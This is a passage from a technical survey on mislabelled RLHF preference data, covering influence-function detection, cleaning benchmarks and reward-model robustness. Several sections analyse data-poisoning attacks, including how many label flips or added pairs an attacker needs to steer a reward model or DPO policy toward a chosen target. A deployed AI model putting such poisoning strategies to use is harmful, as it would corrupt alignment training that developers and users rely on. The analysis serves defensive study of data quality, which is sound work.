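Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be random and may concentrate on close pairs. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of responses and were then asked to explain their choices. In 200 cases, they were shown the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps. When Wu made similar swaps with language models acting as judges, the models accepted the swap more often if their original preference was weak.

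To test whether this matters, Wu flipped 30 per cent of the training pairs in two further ways. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping those with the largest margins left it largely intact. In the smaller model, flipping the small-margin pairs reversed 40 per cent of the test preferences, nearly as many as flipping half of all the labels at random. Flipping the large-margin pairs reversed 23 per cent, slightly more than flipping 30 per cent of the labels at random, even though it had little effect on the average results.

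Wu argues that close pairs drive most of the learning. Their gradients are indeed larger than those of clear pairs when the responses differ by a similar amount. But a label flip shifts the gradient by $v_i$, without the factor that makes close pairs count for more. In a linear reward model, this gives the opposite prediction. Suppose 100 pairs differ in a single quality, 30 of them by three points and 70 by one point, and every label favours the better response. The direction of the learned preference depends on the total number of points on each side:

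- If someone flips the 30 clear pairs, 90 points favour the worse response and 70 favour the better one, so the model learns the wrong preference.
- If someone flips 30 of the close pairs, 130 points favour the better response and 30 favour the worse one, so the model keeps the right preference.

This example does not refute Wu's result, because a neural network could learn a separate rule for the clear pairs if they share a recognisable feature, and so keep its other preferences. But the result does not follow from close pairs having larger gradients, and it comes from two reward models trained on one dataset. It is too early to conclude that mistakes on close pairs generally do the most damage.

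### How many changes a chosen target requires

Theory can give a minimum number of flips for someone who wants training to produce particular parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the unaltered training loss at that target. Training can settle there only if the flipped labels cancel this gradient. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that the number of flips $K$ in log-linear DPO must satisfy

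$$K\ \ge\ \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

The proof assumes every feature vector has length at most 1. Two feature vectors can then differ by at most 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The same argument works for a linear reward model, with the factor $\beta$ left out.

In the ten comparisons worked by hand, eight labels favour a feature and two oppose it. An attacker who wants the reward model to be indifferent to the feature needs its weight to be 0. The gradient at that weight is $10\times0.5-8=-3$, and flipping a favouring label raises it by 1, so the attacker needs three flips to bring it to 0. With 100 comparisons in the same proportions, the gradient is −30 and the attacker needs 30 flips. The minimum number of flips therefore grows in proportion to the size of the dataset when the data consistently oppose the target.

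The minimum is higher if the flips push in different directions. Let $B$ be the largest shift that any one flip causes, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between the shifts of two different pairs. Yang and colleagues show that no set of $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

For example, suppose the required shift has a length of 10 and each flip contributes at most 1. If all the shifts were parallel, the minimum would be 10 flips. If the similarity between any two shifts is at most 0.1, the minimum is 28, and if the shifts are perpendicular, it is 100. These minimums may not be enough, because the available pairs may not combine to give the right direction. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches the target is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

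These minimums apply to an attacker who wants one exact set of parameters. Reversing a single judgement is easier, because many different sets of parameters would do. Using the first-order effect of a flip, the number needed to bring the margin $\Delta_t$ of a target pair down to zero is at least about

$$\frac{\Delta_t}{B\,\|H^{-1}v_t\|}.$$

The estimated number of flips is small if the margin is small or if little other data constrains the directions that matter for the target, which makes $H^{-1}v_t$ long. For the ten comparisons, the estimate is $1.386\times1.6=2.2$ flips, which is below the true minimum of three because the curvature rises with each flip.

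*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies attackers who add new pairs instead of flipping old labels. The paper assumes a linear reward and an attacker who can write responses with any desired difference in features. A new pair with a margin of $x$ under the target weights contributes $x/(1+e^x)$ to the pull along those weights. This contribution peaks at about 0.278, when the margin is about 1.28. Pairs with smaller margins pull less because their responses differ less, and pairs with larger margins pull less because the target model already predicts their labels well.

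The attacker can therefore reach the target by adding enough copies of one well-chosen pair to balance the pull of the existing data. In the worst case, that pull grows with the number of existing pairs, so Nika and colleagues' upper limit on the number of additions grows linearly with the dataset. The theorem proves only that this many pairs are sufficient, although Yang and colleagues cite the work as showing that an attacker needs that many. If the existing data already lead to the target, the attacker needs none. Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum for DPO, but the formula subtracts the size of the existing dataset, so it can give a negative number for large datasets.

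The minimum number of new pairs does grow linearly with the number of existing labels if every new $v_i$ has length at most $B$ and the existing labels consistently oppose the target. Each new pair then adds at most $B$ to the gradient, so cancelling $g^\dagger$ takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/B$ pairs, and $\|g^\dagger\|$ grows with the number of existing labels. None of these results extends directly to a neural reward model, because its reward gradients change during training.

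### When a few pairs are enough

The leaderboard and reward model results are compatible because the number of changes needed to reverse a result depends mainly on how evenly the relevant data are divided. The table gives the smallest number of changes that reverses a preference for one feature, assuming that the feature differs by the same amount in every pair and has no effect on other preferences.

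| Labels for and against the feature | Flips needed | Opposing pairs to add | Favouring pairs to remove |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 and 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 80 and 20 | 31 | 61 | 61 |
| 510 and 490 | 11 | 21 | 21 |

Reversing the preference takes fewer flips with 1,000 almost evenly divided labels than with 100 labels that mostly agree. The top of Chatbot Arena resembles the last row, with many votes but almost no difference between the leaders. Average accuracy on a varied test set depends on many comparisons of every kind, including clear ones like those in the third row. A few wrong labels can therefore reverse some close judgements and leave the average almost unchanged. A developer learns little from the reward model's overall accuracy about the stability of one particular judgement, such as whether a flattering answer scores higher than a correct one.

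How the changes are chosen matters just as much. Random flips hit labels on both sides of a question and partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose to flip only the labels that support the preference. With 510 labels in favour and 490 against, flipping 11 labels at random would reduce the lead of 20 by only about 0.4 on average, whereas flipping 11 favouring labels would turn it into a deficit of 2. Wu's results for random flips are therefore a poor guide to how many flips an attacker would need. Occasional careless labels would also do far less damage than the leaderboard results suggest.

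Random mistakes do more harm where the data are sparse. Suppose only five training pairs bear on a feature, with three labels in favour of it and two against, and each label has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. The majority is then reversed 22 per cent of the time. With 300 labels in favour and 200 against, flips at the same rate would almost never reverse it. A reward model trained on 100,000 pairs may still have only a few about a rare medical condition or an unusual programming language, and its preferences on those topics could depend on one or two labels.

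The distinction between crowded and sparse topics is less sharp for neural networks, because they also apply what they learn from pairs on other topics. Thousands of comparisons about factual accuracy may produce the right preference on a medical question that few training pairs cover, or the wrong one if the accurate answers in those comparisons also tended to be longer. The number of pairs on a topic is therefore only a rough guide to how fragile a preference is. A more direct check, following the leaderboard method, would be to find the pairs with the greatest influence on the margin in question, remove them and retrain with several seeds. If the margin consistently changes sign, the preference depended on those pairs. If it does not, removing a different small set might still reverse the preference.

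## How well do the scores find mislabelled pairs?

Influence scores rank mislabelled pairs near the top much more often than chance would, but most pairs in a long flagged list are still labelled correctly. The best evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who used eight-billion-parameter reward models to look for two kinds of biased label. There is less evidence that deleting or correcting the flagged pairs produces a better reward model. Cleaning methods that need less computation have improved models trained with DPO, but no known study compares the best of them with influence functions.

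### How many labels are wrong

Most of these studies use HH-RLHF, a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Estimates of the share of its labels that are wrong range from 13 to 39 per cent, partly because researchers measured different things.

Rereading the pairs gives the lowest figure. Min and colleagues had four people, two of them co-authors, judge 100 random pairs from the helpfulness data. The annotators did not know the original labels and could declare a tie. They contradicted 13 labels, agreed with 69 and called 18 pairs ties. In 100 random pairs from another part of the data, called helpful-online, they contradicted 33 labels, agreed with 59 and called 8 pairs ties. The 95 per cent intervals for the share of contradicted labels are roughly 8 to 21 per cent and 25 to 43 per cent, so this share probably differs between the two parts.

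In this survey, a label is "wrong" if new readers disagree with it, but readers also disagree with each other. When two of the researchers rated how flattering 100 responses were, their Cohen's kappa was 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The highest figure comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026). In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, they ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions, on the whole HH-RLHF dataset, including the judgements on harmlessness. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples, or 39 per cent.

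The 39 per cent figure is probably too high. The number of examples is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the analysis treated each response as a separate example, labelled good or bad. A model given only a mediocre chosen response may reasonably classify it as bad, even though the comparison was correct. The same procedure flagged 48 per cent of SHP, another set of human preferences, which is about what it would flag if the labels were unpredictable. In three datasets that rate each response on an absolute scale, it flagged only 1.4 to 6.1 per cent.

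The accuracy of reward models also puts an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. The smaller model that Wu trained on unaltered HH-RLHF labels matched about two thirds of the test labels. If the errors were unpredictable, no model could match more labels than are correct, so at most about a third could be wrong. The share could be higher only if the errors followed a pattern the model had learned, such as a preference for long answers.

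### A test with planted flips

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires knowing which labels are wrong, so Min and colleagues planted errors in two sets of 15,000 pairs. For the length test, they took a random 20 per cent of the pairs and made every label favour the longer response. About two thirds of those labels already did, so this flipped 984 labels, or 6.56 per cent of the set. For the flattery test, they had two language models rate each response's flattery from 1 to 5, then flipped the label where the chosen response scored lower than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points. This changed 4.17 per cent of the labels.

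They trained a reward model on each set for four epochs, then ranked the training pairs by how harmful they were to the matching target set, which favoured short or unflattering answers. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random flipped pair above a random unflipped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

The table compares influence with four other ways of ranking the pairs. Average precision is the share of flagged pairs that are planted flips, averaged over every possible length of the flagged list. A random ranking would score 0.066 in the length test and 0.042 in the flattery test.

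| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, flattery | Average precision, length | Average precision, flattery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.083 | 0.047 |

Confidence ranks pairs in the same order as the margin, and entropy ranks them by how unsure the model is. The last two methods measure how far a training pair's internal representation lies from those of the target pairs. For both, the researchers tried every layer of the network and kept the one with the highest AUC. This gave the two methods an advantage, but influence still performed much better.

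Influence had an advantage over confidence and entropy because only influence uses a target set, which represents the kind of error to look for. The target set can be small, since the AUC levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for flattery. A developer who does not know which bias to look for would have to use a more general target set.

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, two language models from 2024, which response in each pair was more helpful and honest, and flagged the pair if the model disagreed with its label. This produces one list of flagged pairs instead of a ranking, so they compared the share of planted flips each method found at the same rate of false alarms. Influence scores outperformed GPT-4o by 5.3 per cent in the length test and 14.8 per cent in the flattery test, and Gemini by 25.6 and 11.9 per cent. Giving Gemini up to 50 worked examples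 instead of three did not help.

The test understates how well a good judge performs, because some labels were already wrong before any were flipped for the test. Suppose someone's judgements always matched the survey of random pairs. In the flattery data, this person would flag 33 per cent of the unflipped pairs, and each would count as a false alarm. The person would also accept about 33 per cent of the flipped pairs, because flipping had corrected labels that were already wrong. If ties rank in the middle, the person's AUC would be only 0.64, lower than the 0.711 for influence. In the length test it would be about 0.83.

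These figures assume that the flipped pairs originally had the same error rate as the rest, so they are only a rough guide, but they still change how to interpret the comparison with language models. Influence scores can beat a faithful judge in the flattery test because they are used to find labels that reward flattery, whereas the judge is used to find labels that are wrong for any reason.

### How many pairs someone would have to read

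An AUC of 0.8 sounds high, but flipped pairs are rare, so false alarms outnumber them. As an illustration, assume that the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow two normal distributions with equal spread. If $d$ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\big(d/\sqrt2\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.8 gives $d=1.19$. To catch half of the 984 flipped pairs, the threshold must sit at their average score. A share $\Phi(-1.19)=0.117$ of the 14,016 unflipped pairs also lies above it. The list therefore contains 492 flipped pairs and about 1,640 others, so a reviewer would read about 2,100 pairs, of which 23 per cent are planted flips. Reading the same number of random pairs would find about 140 flips instead of 492.

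The measured figures are close to this illustration. The two normal distributions imply an average precision of about 0.27, compared with the measured 0.237. But at the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the flips, the real detector did slightly better, leaving 66.4 per cent of the unflipped pairs unflagged compared with the predicted 63.6 per cent. The real ranking must therefore have been less precise than the illustration nearer the top, where a reviewer starts. Labels that were already wrong before the test flipped any may explain this, since the test counts them as false alarms.

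Finding most of the flips takes much more reading. In the length test, catching 80 per cent of them meant flagging about 5,500 pairs, or 37 per cent of the data, and only 14 per cent of those pairs were planted flips. In the flattery test, catching 80 per cent meant flagging more than half of the data. The ranking saved little work there, because about 6 per cent of the flagged pairs were planted flips, compared with 4 per cent of all pairs.

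Influence functions can do far better when the right answer is clear. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90 per cent of the wrong labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with under 1 per cent false alarms. At those rates, a list of about 1,000 pairs would contain about 890 of the 984 flips. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still scored higher on average than correctly labelled ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped much more. According to the study, this may be because the training data was limited, the model was more complex and the Hessian was restricted to the last layer. Both results are for image classifiers, but preference pairs are probably more like X-rays than digits, because competent people often disagree about the right label.

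### Errors that were already in the data

Planted flips only approximate real mistakes, so Min and colleagues also trained reward models on the original labels. The same four annotators judged the 100 pairs ranked most harmful to each target set.

With the target set that favoured short answers, the scores picked out 47 pairs with wrong labels, 38 with correct labels and 15 ties, while the random sample had 13 wrong labels. With the unflattering target set, they picked out 55 wrong labels, compared with 33 in the random sample. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The improvement over random reading was much greater for length (3.6 times as many errors) than for flattery (1.7 times).

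In one of the highest-ranked pairs, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response was long and recommended a car-sharing app for getting a jump-start. The rejected response suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number, which would have helped. In other examples too, the longer response was chosen despite containing false statements.

The survey is the most practical evidence for influence scores on reward models, because someone can read the 100 top-ranked pairs in a day or two and expect about half of the labels to be wrong. But it covers only the top of the ranking. If 13 per cent of the 15,000 labels are wrong, the data contain about 1,950 errors, and the top 100 pairs held 47 of them, or 2.4 per cent. The survey also compared influence only with random selection, so it does not show that influence finds real errors better than ranking by margin.

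### Training again on the corrected data

A developer who finds wrong labels can flip them or delete the pairs, then retrain the reward model. In the length test, Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the 984 most harmful pairs, matching the number of planted errors. Accuracy on the target set rose from 49.9 to 59.4 per cent, slightly above the 58.5 per cent of a model trained without planted errors. Flipping 1.5 times as many labels raised it to 64.1 per cent.

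Much of this gain probably came from teaching the reward model to prefer short answers. In the two-normal illustration, only about 310 of the top 984 pairs are planted flips. Reversing all 984 labels would undo those but also change about 670 others. About 1,350 labels would then differ from the originals, more than before the correction. Some of the 670 other changes would have fixed mistakes in the original labels. But as accuracy on the target set rose to 64.1 per cent, accuracy on pairs where the longer response was chosen fell from 44.9 to 38.1 per cent. The researchers also measured the gain on the same target pairs they had used to choose which labels to reverse.

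Accuracy across both groups of pairs rose only from 47.1 to 49.3 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for the model trained without planted errors. All three figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which is strange for a trained reward model, especially as Wu's models did much better on the same dataset. Until someone explains this, the length result is weak evidence that correcting labels improves reward models in general.

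The flattery results look more normal. Overall accuracy rose from 64.2 to 70.1 per cent after the largest correction, compared with 67.9 per cent for the model trained without planted errors. But the validation set had only 321 pairs, so the improvement amounts to 19 more correct judgements.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested deletion instead, with a cleaner design. They deleted the pairs scored as most harmful, retrained their summary reward model, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 pairs not used in the scoring. The best result was a gain of 1.5 percentage points after deleting 10 per cent of the pairs. This was not statistically significant, since accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Deleting 15 per cent left accuracy about the same as with the full dataset.

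A larger gain would have been surprising, because in Wu's experiment the smaller reward model lost only 0.9 points when a random 10 per cent of the labels were flipped. Removing a similar number of errors might gain about as much. Reliably detecting a one-point gain would take roughly 10,000 or more test pairs and several training seeds, so the pruning test was too small to show whether the influence scores had found the mislabelled pairs.

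To save computation, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias left out the text being summarised, so the reward model had less information than the labellers. It would score a fluent but false summary highly, and a correct label against that summary might look like a mistake.

Deleting the pairs that seemed most helpful had a much larger effect than deleting those that seemed most harmful. Removing the top 30 per cent by gradient dot product lowered accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30 per cent by influence lowered it only to about 56 per cent. The plain dot product, which ignores curvature, was thus better at finding the pairs that contributed most to accuracy. Influence was better at finding harmful pairs. Deleting them by influence gave a small gain, while deleting them by dot product did about as well as random deletion.

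The result for harmful pairs is hard to reconcile with the two methods' broad agreement on which pairs were most harmful. If two lists contain mostly the same pairs, deleting either one should have about the same effect. Sampling error could easily explain the difference. Curvature may help find harmful pairs, but this experiment is not strong evidence that it does.

An experiment with DPO suggests that the most helpful pairs may be worth removing as well as the most harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues scored the training pairs at each checkpoint, then continued training on pairs from one part of the ranking at a time. The most harmful pairs raised the loss on held-out data and pushed the average margin below zero, as expected. The most helpful pairs lowered the loss at first, but it later rose again because training widened the margins of a few pairs and narrowed those of many others. Only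 pairs from the middle of the ranking gave steady improvement. It may therefore be better to avoid training too heavily on pairs with high influence scores in either direction, even if their labels are correct.

### Cheaper ways to clean the data

Most people who clean preference data do not use influence functions. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 other methods on four datasets. They cleaned each dataset, trained Llama-3-8B on the result with DPO, and scored the model's answers with a separate reward model. The benchmark therefore measures the quality of the trained language model, not the accuracy of a reward model.

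Some methods compare each label with a judge's preference and treat any disagreement as an error. The judge can be GPT-4o or a committee of six public reward models. The committee flags a pair when more than half of its models disagree with the label. The reward gap method trains eight reward models on the dataset and flags the pairs with the lowest average margins. Other methods ignore the labels, such as one that uses an automatic tagger to keep the 6,000 most complex prompts. The table gives the average score of the trained models' answers. These scores can be compared only within a column.

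| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
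| Complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that the committee majority rejected gave the highest score on every dataset. Removing pairs also beat flipping their labels in 16 of the benchmark's 20 comparisons of the two. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. No label would make those pairs useful. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

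Imprecise detection is another reason to remove flagged pairs rather than flip their labels, because flipping reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. In the illustration where 23 per cent of the 2,100 flagged pairs are planted flips, flipping every flagged label would correct 492 labels and reverse about 1,640 others. Removing the pairs would discard 14 per cent of the data but add no new errors.

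The committee may lead partly because the final scorer is also a reward model and could share preferences with it that people do not have. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare 200 answers from each model with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. The committee was best only on HelpSteer2 in this comparison. Keeping only complex prompts did better on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, even though that method does not use the labels. A better model after cleaning therefore does not prove that the method found wrong labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known errors, their benchmark cannot measure how many errors a method finds or how many false alarms it raises.

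Training methods can also reduce the effect of wrong labels without producing a list for review. Pan and colleagues do this for reward models that score single responses, by leaving out the examples whose labels conflict most with those of similar examples. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, their method cut the mean squared error on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, from 0.083 to 0.063. The best of 15 existing methods for noisy labels, which did not include influence functions, reached 0.066, so most of the gain was already available. Their method also needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong, which the researchers got from Cleanlab.

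### Margins as a substitute

The margin did poorly in Min and colleagues' test, but it may be more useful before the model has memorised the labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's margin with a running average during DPO training and uses the result to weight three treatments: trusting the label, reversing it or treating the pair as a tie.

With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the weight for reversal separated flipped pairs from the rest with an AUC of 0.731. Cho and colleagues trained for one epoch in their main experiments, whereas Min and colleagues trained for four, which gave their reward model more chances to memorise wrong labels. The datasets and the kinds of flip also differed, so the two AUCs do not prove that early margins are better.

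The reversal weights are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. When 5 per cent of the labels were flipped, the reversal weights made up 26.5 per cent of the total weight. Some of the excess may reflect real errors in the original data, but Cho and colleagues warn against reading the weights as an audit of the labels. The weights determine a training step that suits the current model, which may itself be wrong.

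Margins can also help choose which pairs people should label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o. They reversed the labels that conflicted most strongly with its scores and sent the next most doubtful pairs to people. They then trained a new reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6 per cent of the data raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent. On a dataset of summaries, labels for 7 per cent raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent.

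Ranking by margin was only one part of this success. The researchers also repeated each human label several times in the training data and left out pairs they considered uncertain. Without those two steps, five rounds of human labelling on HH-RLHF raised accuracy only from 75.0 to 75.8 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the full method. With no human labels, accuracy reached 75.7 per cent. The researchers were looking for mistakes by GPT-4o and took the human labels as correct. Finding mistakes by human labellers is a different and possibly harder problem, because no cleaner set of labels exists to check against.

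### Newer language models as judges

The two language models in Min and colleagues' test are much weaker than current ones, so we can learn little from their results about how influence compares with a good judge today. A stronger model could check facts, follow longer conversations and recognise when both responses are bad. That last ability would have helped in PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li examined pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. If both were harmful, GPT-4o still had to prefer one, so it kept the pair about half the time.

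*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to audit HH-RLHF. The method finds the 15 examples most similar to each record, looks for contradictions among them and uses Gemini to choose between the responses in a pair. The study then uses DPO to test whether repairing or removing the flagged pairs improves a language model. It also checks the evaluation data for wrong labels, which limit measured accuracy. If 13 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will score only 87 per cent.

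No known study has compared influence scores with a current language model at finding wrong labels in a reward model's training data. A fair comparison would use real errors as well as planted ones, and people would check the same number of pairs from each method. For example, influence scores, early margins, a reward model committee and a current language model could each nominate 500 pairs from the same 15,000. People would then judge these pairs and a random sample without knowing which method had chosen each pair. This would take a few thousand human judgements and would also show whether the methods find the same mistakes. If influence scores mainly find labels that reward length or flattery while a language model mainly finds factual errors, a developer would gain more from using both than from improving either one.

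## Does a harmful score mean that the label is wrong?

No. A harmful score means that giving the pair more weight would raise this reward model's loss on this target set. A wrong label can cause that, but so can a preference that the model has already learned too strongly, or an honest opinion that conflicts with the labels in the target set. When Min and colleagues had people reread the 100 pairs most harmful to a target set of short answers, the readers agreed with 38 of the labels.

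### Harmful pairs without mistakes

At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the pairs add up to zero, so their influence scores do too:

$$\sum_i -g_t^\top H^{-1}g_i=-g_t^\top H^{-1}\sum_i g_i=0.$$

When a reward model is trained to convergence without regularization, the influence scores of its training pairs sum to zero. Unless every score is zero, some pairs must then be harmful and others helpful, even if every label is correct. Early stopping and regularization make the sum differ from zero, but we should still expect a mix of harmful and helpful pairs.

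In the ten comparisons worked by hand, the target set determines which pairs are harmful. Eight labels favour a feature and two oppose it, so the model gives the feature an 80 per cent chance of winning. The table lists the estimated change in average target loss if one pair counts twice.

| Share of target labels favouring the feature | Extra opposing pair | Extra favouring pair |
|---|---:|---:|
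| 90% | +0.0500 (harmful) | −0.0125 (helpful) |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.0500 (helpful) | +0.0125 (harmful) |

In the last row, the favouring pairs are harmful even though 70 per cent of the target labels agree with them. The model's 80 per cent confidence is too high for this target set, and another favouring pair would raise it further. In the middle row, the target set has the same mix of labels as the training data, and every score is zero. The scores therefore reflect differences between the two sets, and wrong training labels are only one such difference. Overfitting adds another in a large reward model, because the model fits the training labels better than the target labels.

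### Changing the target set

Min and colleagues kept the reward model and its training labels fixed and changed only the target set. In the length test, the target set that favoured short answers gave an AUC of 0.800 for finding the planted flips. A target set of 3,492 pairs in which the longer response was chosen gave an AUC of 0.202. Using all 6,121 pairs gave an AUC between the two that was still better than guessing.

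The researchers interpret the AUC of 0.202 as a failure to separate length from quality. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, close to the first result. The flipped labels taught the model to prefer long answers, which helped on a target set that favours them. A developer who used that target set to filter labels would have kept the flipped labels and deleted many correct ones.

A target set can also express the right preference and still work poorly. The team built one from HelpSteer2, another public dataset, using 145 pairs in which the shorter response had the higher helpfulness rating. The AUC fell to 0.620. A shortage of pairs does not explain the drop, because about 50 pairs from the original dataset were enough. The HelpSteer2 prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and a newer language model wrote the responses, so these pairs may differ from the training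 pairs in many ways besides length.

An experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues on small language models shows how such differences can mislead. They trained one model with the examples that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact, and another without them. This confirmed that the first model had learned the property from those examples. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but some did not contain the property. A high score can come from another feature that a training example shares with the target. This can easily happen with preference pairs, because two responses often differ in length, tone and accuracy at once.

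### Learning an expert's priorities

If an expert labels the target set, the scores measure how well each training pair serves that expert's preferences. Min and colleagues' simulation of Alice and Bob relies on this. Alice, the expert, gives correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she marks answers down slightly for length. The researchers tried five sets of weights for Bob, such as 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, and all of them reward length. At the start, Bob agreed with Alice on 73 per cent of his pairs. The adjustment takes four steps:

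1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels and score his pairs by their influence on Alice's target set.
2. Split his pairs at the median score into a more harmful half and a more helpful half.
3. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's four quality ratings from those of the chosen response.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two halves using these differences, and give Bob its weights.

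Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by 2.2 points. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough to produce these gains. Using distances between internal representations instead of influence moved Bob further from Alice.

The median split put half of Bob's pairs in the harmful group, although Alice disagreed with only 27 per cent of his labels. She therefore agreed with at least 46 per cent of the labels in that group. Many individual scores did not reliably indicate whether a label was right, but the pattern across thousands of pairs showed which qualities Bob overvalued.

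No people took part, and a real labeller could not adopt four new weights exactly. The simulation also assumes that Bob has no quality ratings for the responses in Alice's target set. If he had them, he could fit the four weights directly to her 432 labels, without a reward model or influence scores. The method teaches the preferences of whoever labels the target set, so with the roles reversed it would presumably teach Alice to prefer longer answers.

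### Separate scores for separate behaviours

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used target sets that did not represent anyone's preferences. They trained four language models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses, then continued with either DPO or reinforcement learning from a reward model. On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150 per cent, truthfulness fell by 25 per cent and leaks of private information rose by 12 per cent. Performance on a test of recognising immoral actions improved by 31 per cent, and toxicity hardly changed.

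To trace these changes to the data, the researchers built a target set for each behaviour from a model's outputs before and after a training step, then scored the training pairs with DataInf. For reinforcement learning, they computed the scores on the reward model, because its rewards drive the changes in the language model. A pair with a high contribution score pushed the language model towards the observed change, whether that change was good or bad.

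In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the chosen response recommends malware. This pair worked against the improvement in ethics. But the label could still be correct if the labeller had to pick the more helpful response, so a harmful score for ethics does not necessarily mean that the label is wrong.

The study's average scores are harder to interpret. With outputs from a 6.9-billion-parameter model as the target, the reward model's training pairs had an average contribution of 0.088 to the change in privacy and −0.017 to the change in truthfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers say that the averages match the benchmark results, and that a low average means a few pairs caused most of the change. But at the minimum of the training loss, the average is zero for every behaviour. This is also true with DataInf, because its scores are proportional to each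 pair's gradient. The averages may therefore mostly show how far training was from finished. The individual scores do not have this problem, but the main evidence for them is that they usually matched intuition on examples the researchers picked, which is weaker evidence than retraining.

### The same pair in two models

A pair's score also depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose 80 per cent of target labels favour the feature from the ten comparisons. One model, whose training stopped early, gives the feature a 73 per cent chance of winning, and another gives it 88 per cent. Adding another pair that favours the feature raises both probabilities, which moves the first closer to 80 per cent and the second further away. The pair is therefore helpful in the first model and harmful in the second, even though its label and the target set are the same.

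Zhang and colleagues argue from their DPO experiments that data quality depends on the model as well as the data. In one comparison, they selected pairs using GPT-4's quality scores, which do not depend on the model being trained. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the one it gave before DPO. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions, selection raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 78.4 to 81.1 per cent but left Qwen3-8B's at about 64 per cent. On another benchmark, Llama gained 6.6 points and Qwen lost 10, though much of that difference could be chance because there were only 80 prompts. The same selection can therefore benefit models differently. The results do not prove that any particular pair helped one model and harmed another, because the researchers did not retrain the models with individual pairs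 removed.

### Why the most helpful pairs overfitted

Zhang and colleagues' test of training on separate parts of the ranking used pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from GPT-4. After each of five epochs of DPO, they split the training pairs into thirds by gradient dot product, and they measured the results of further training on 300 test pairs. Because only the middle third gave steady improvement, their truncated influence function keeps a pair $d$ only if its score $s(d)$ lies between two cut-offs:

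$$\delta_{\text{small}}<s(d)<\delta_{\text{large}}.$$

The researchers suggest that the target set is an imperfect guide because preferences are subjective. They show that errors in the target labels weaken the correlation between measured and true influence, which makes the top of the ranking less reliable. But pairs at the top of a noisy ranking should still be better on average than those in the middle, so these errors do not explain the result.

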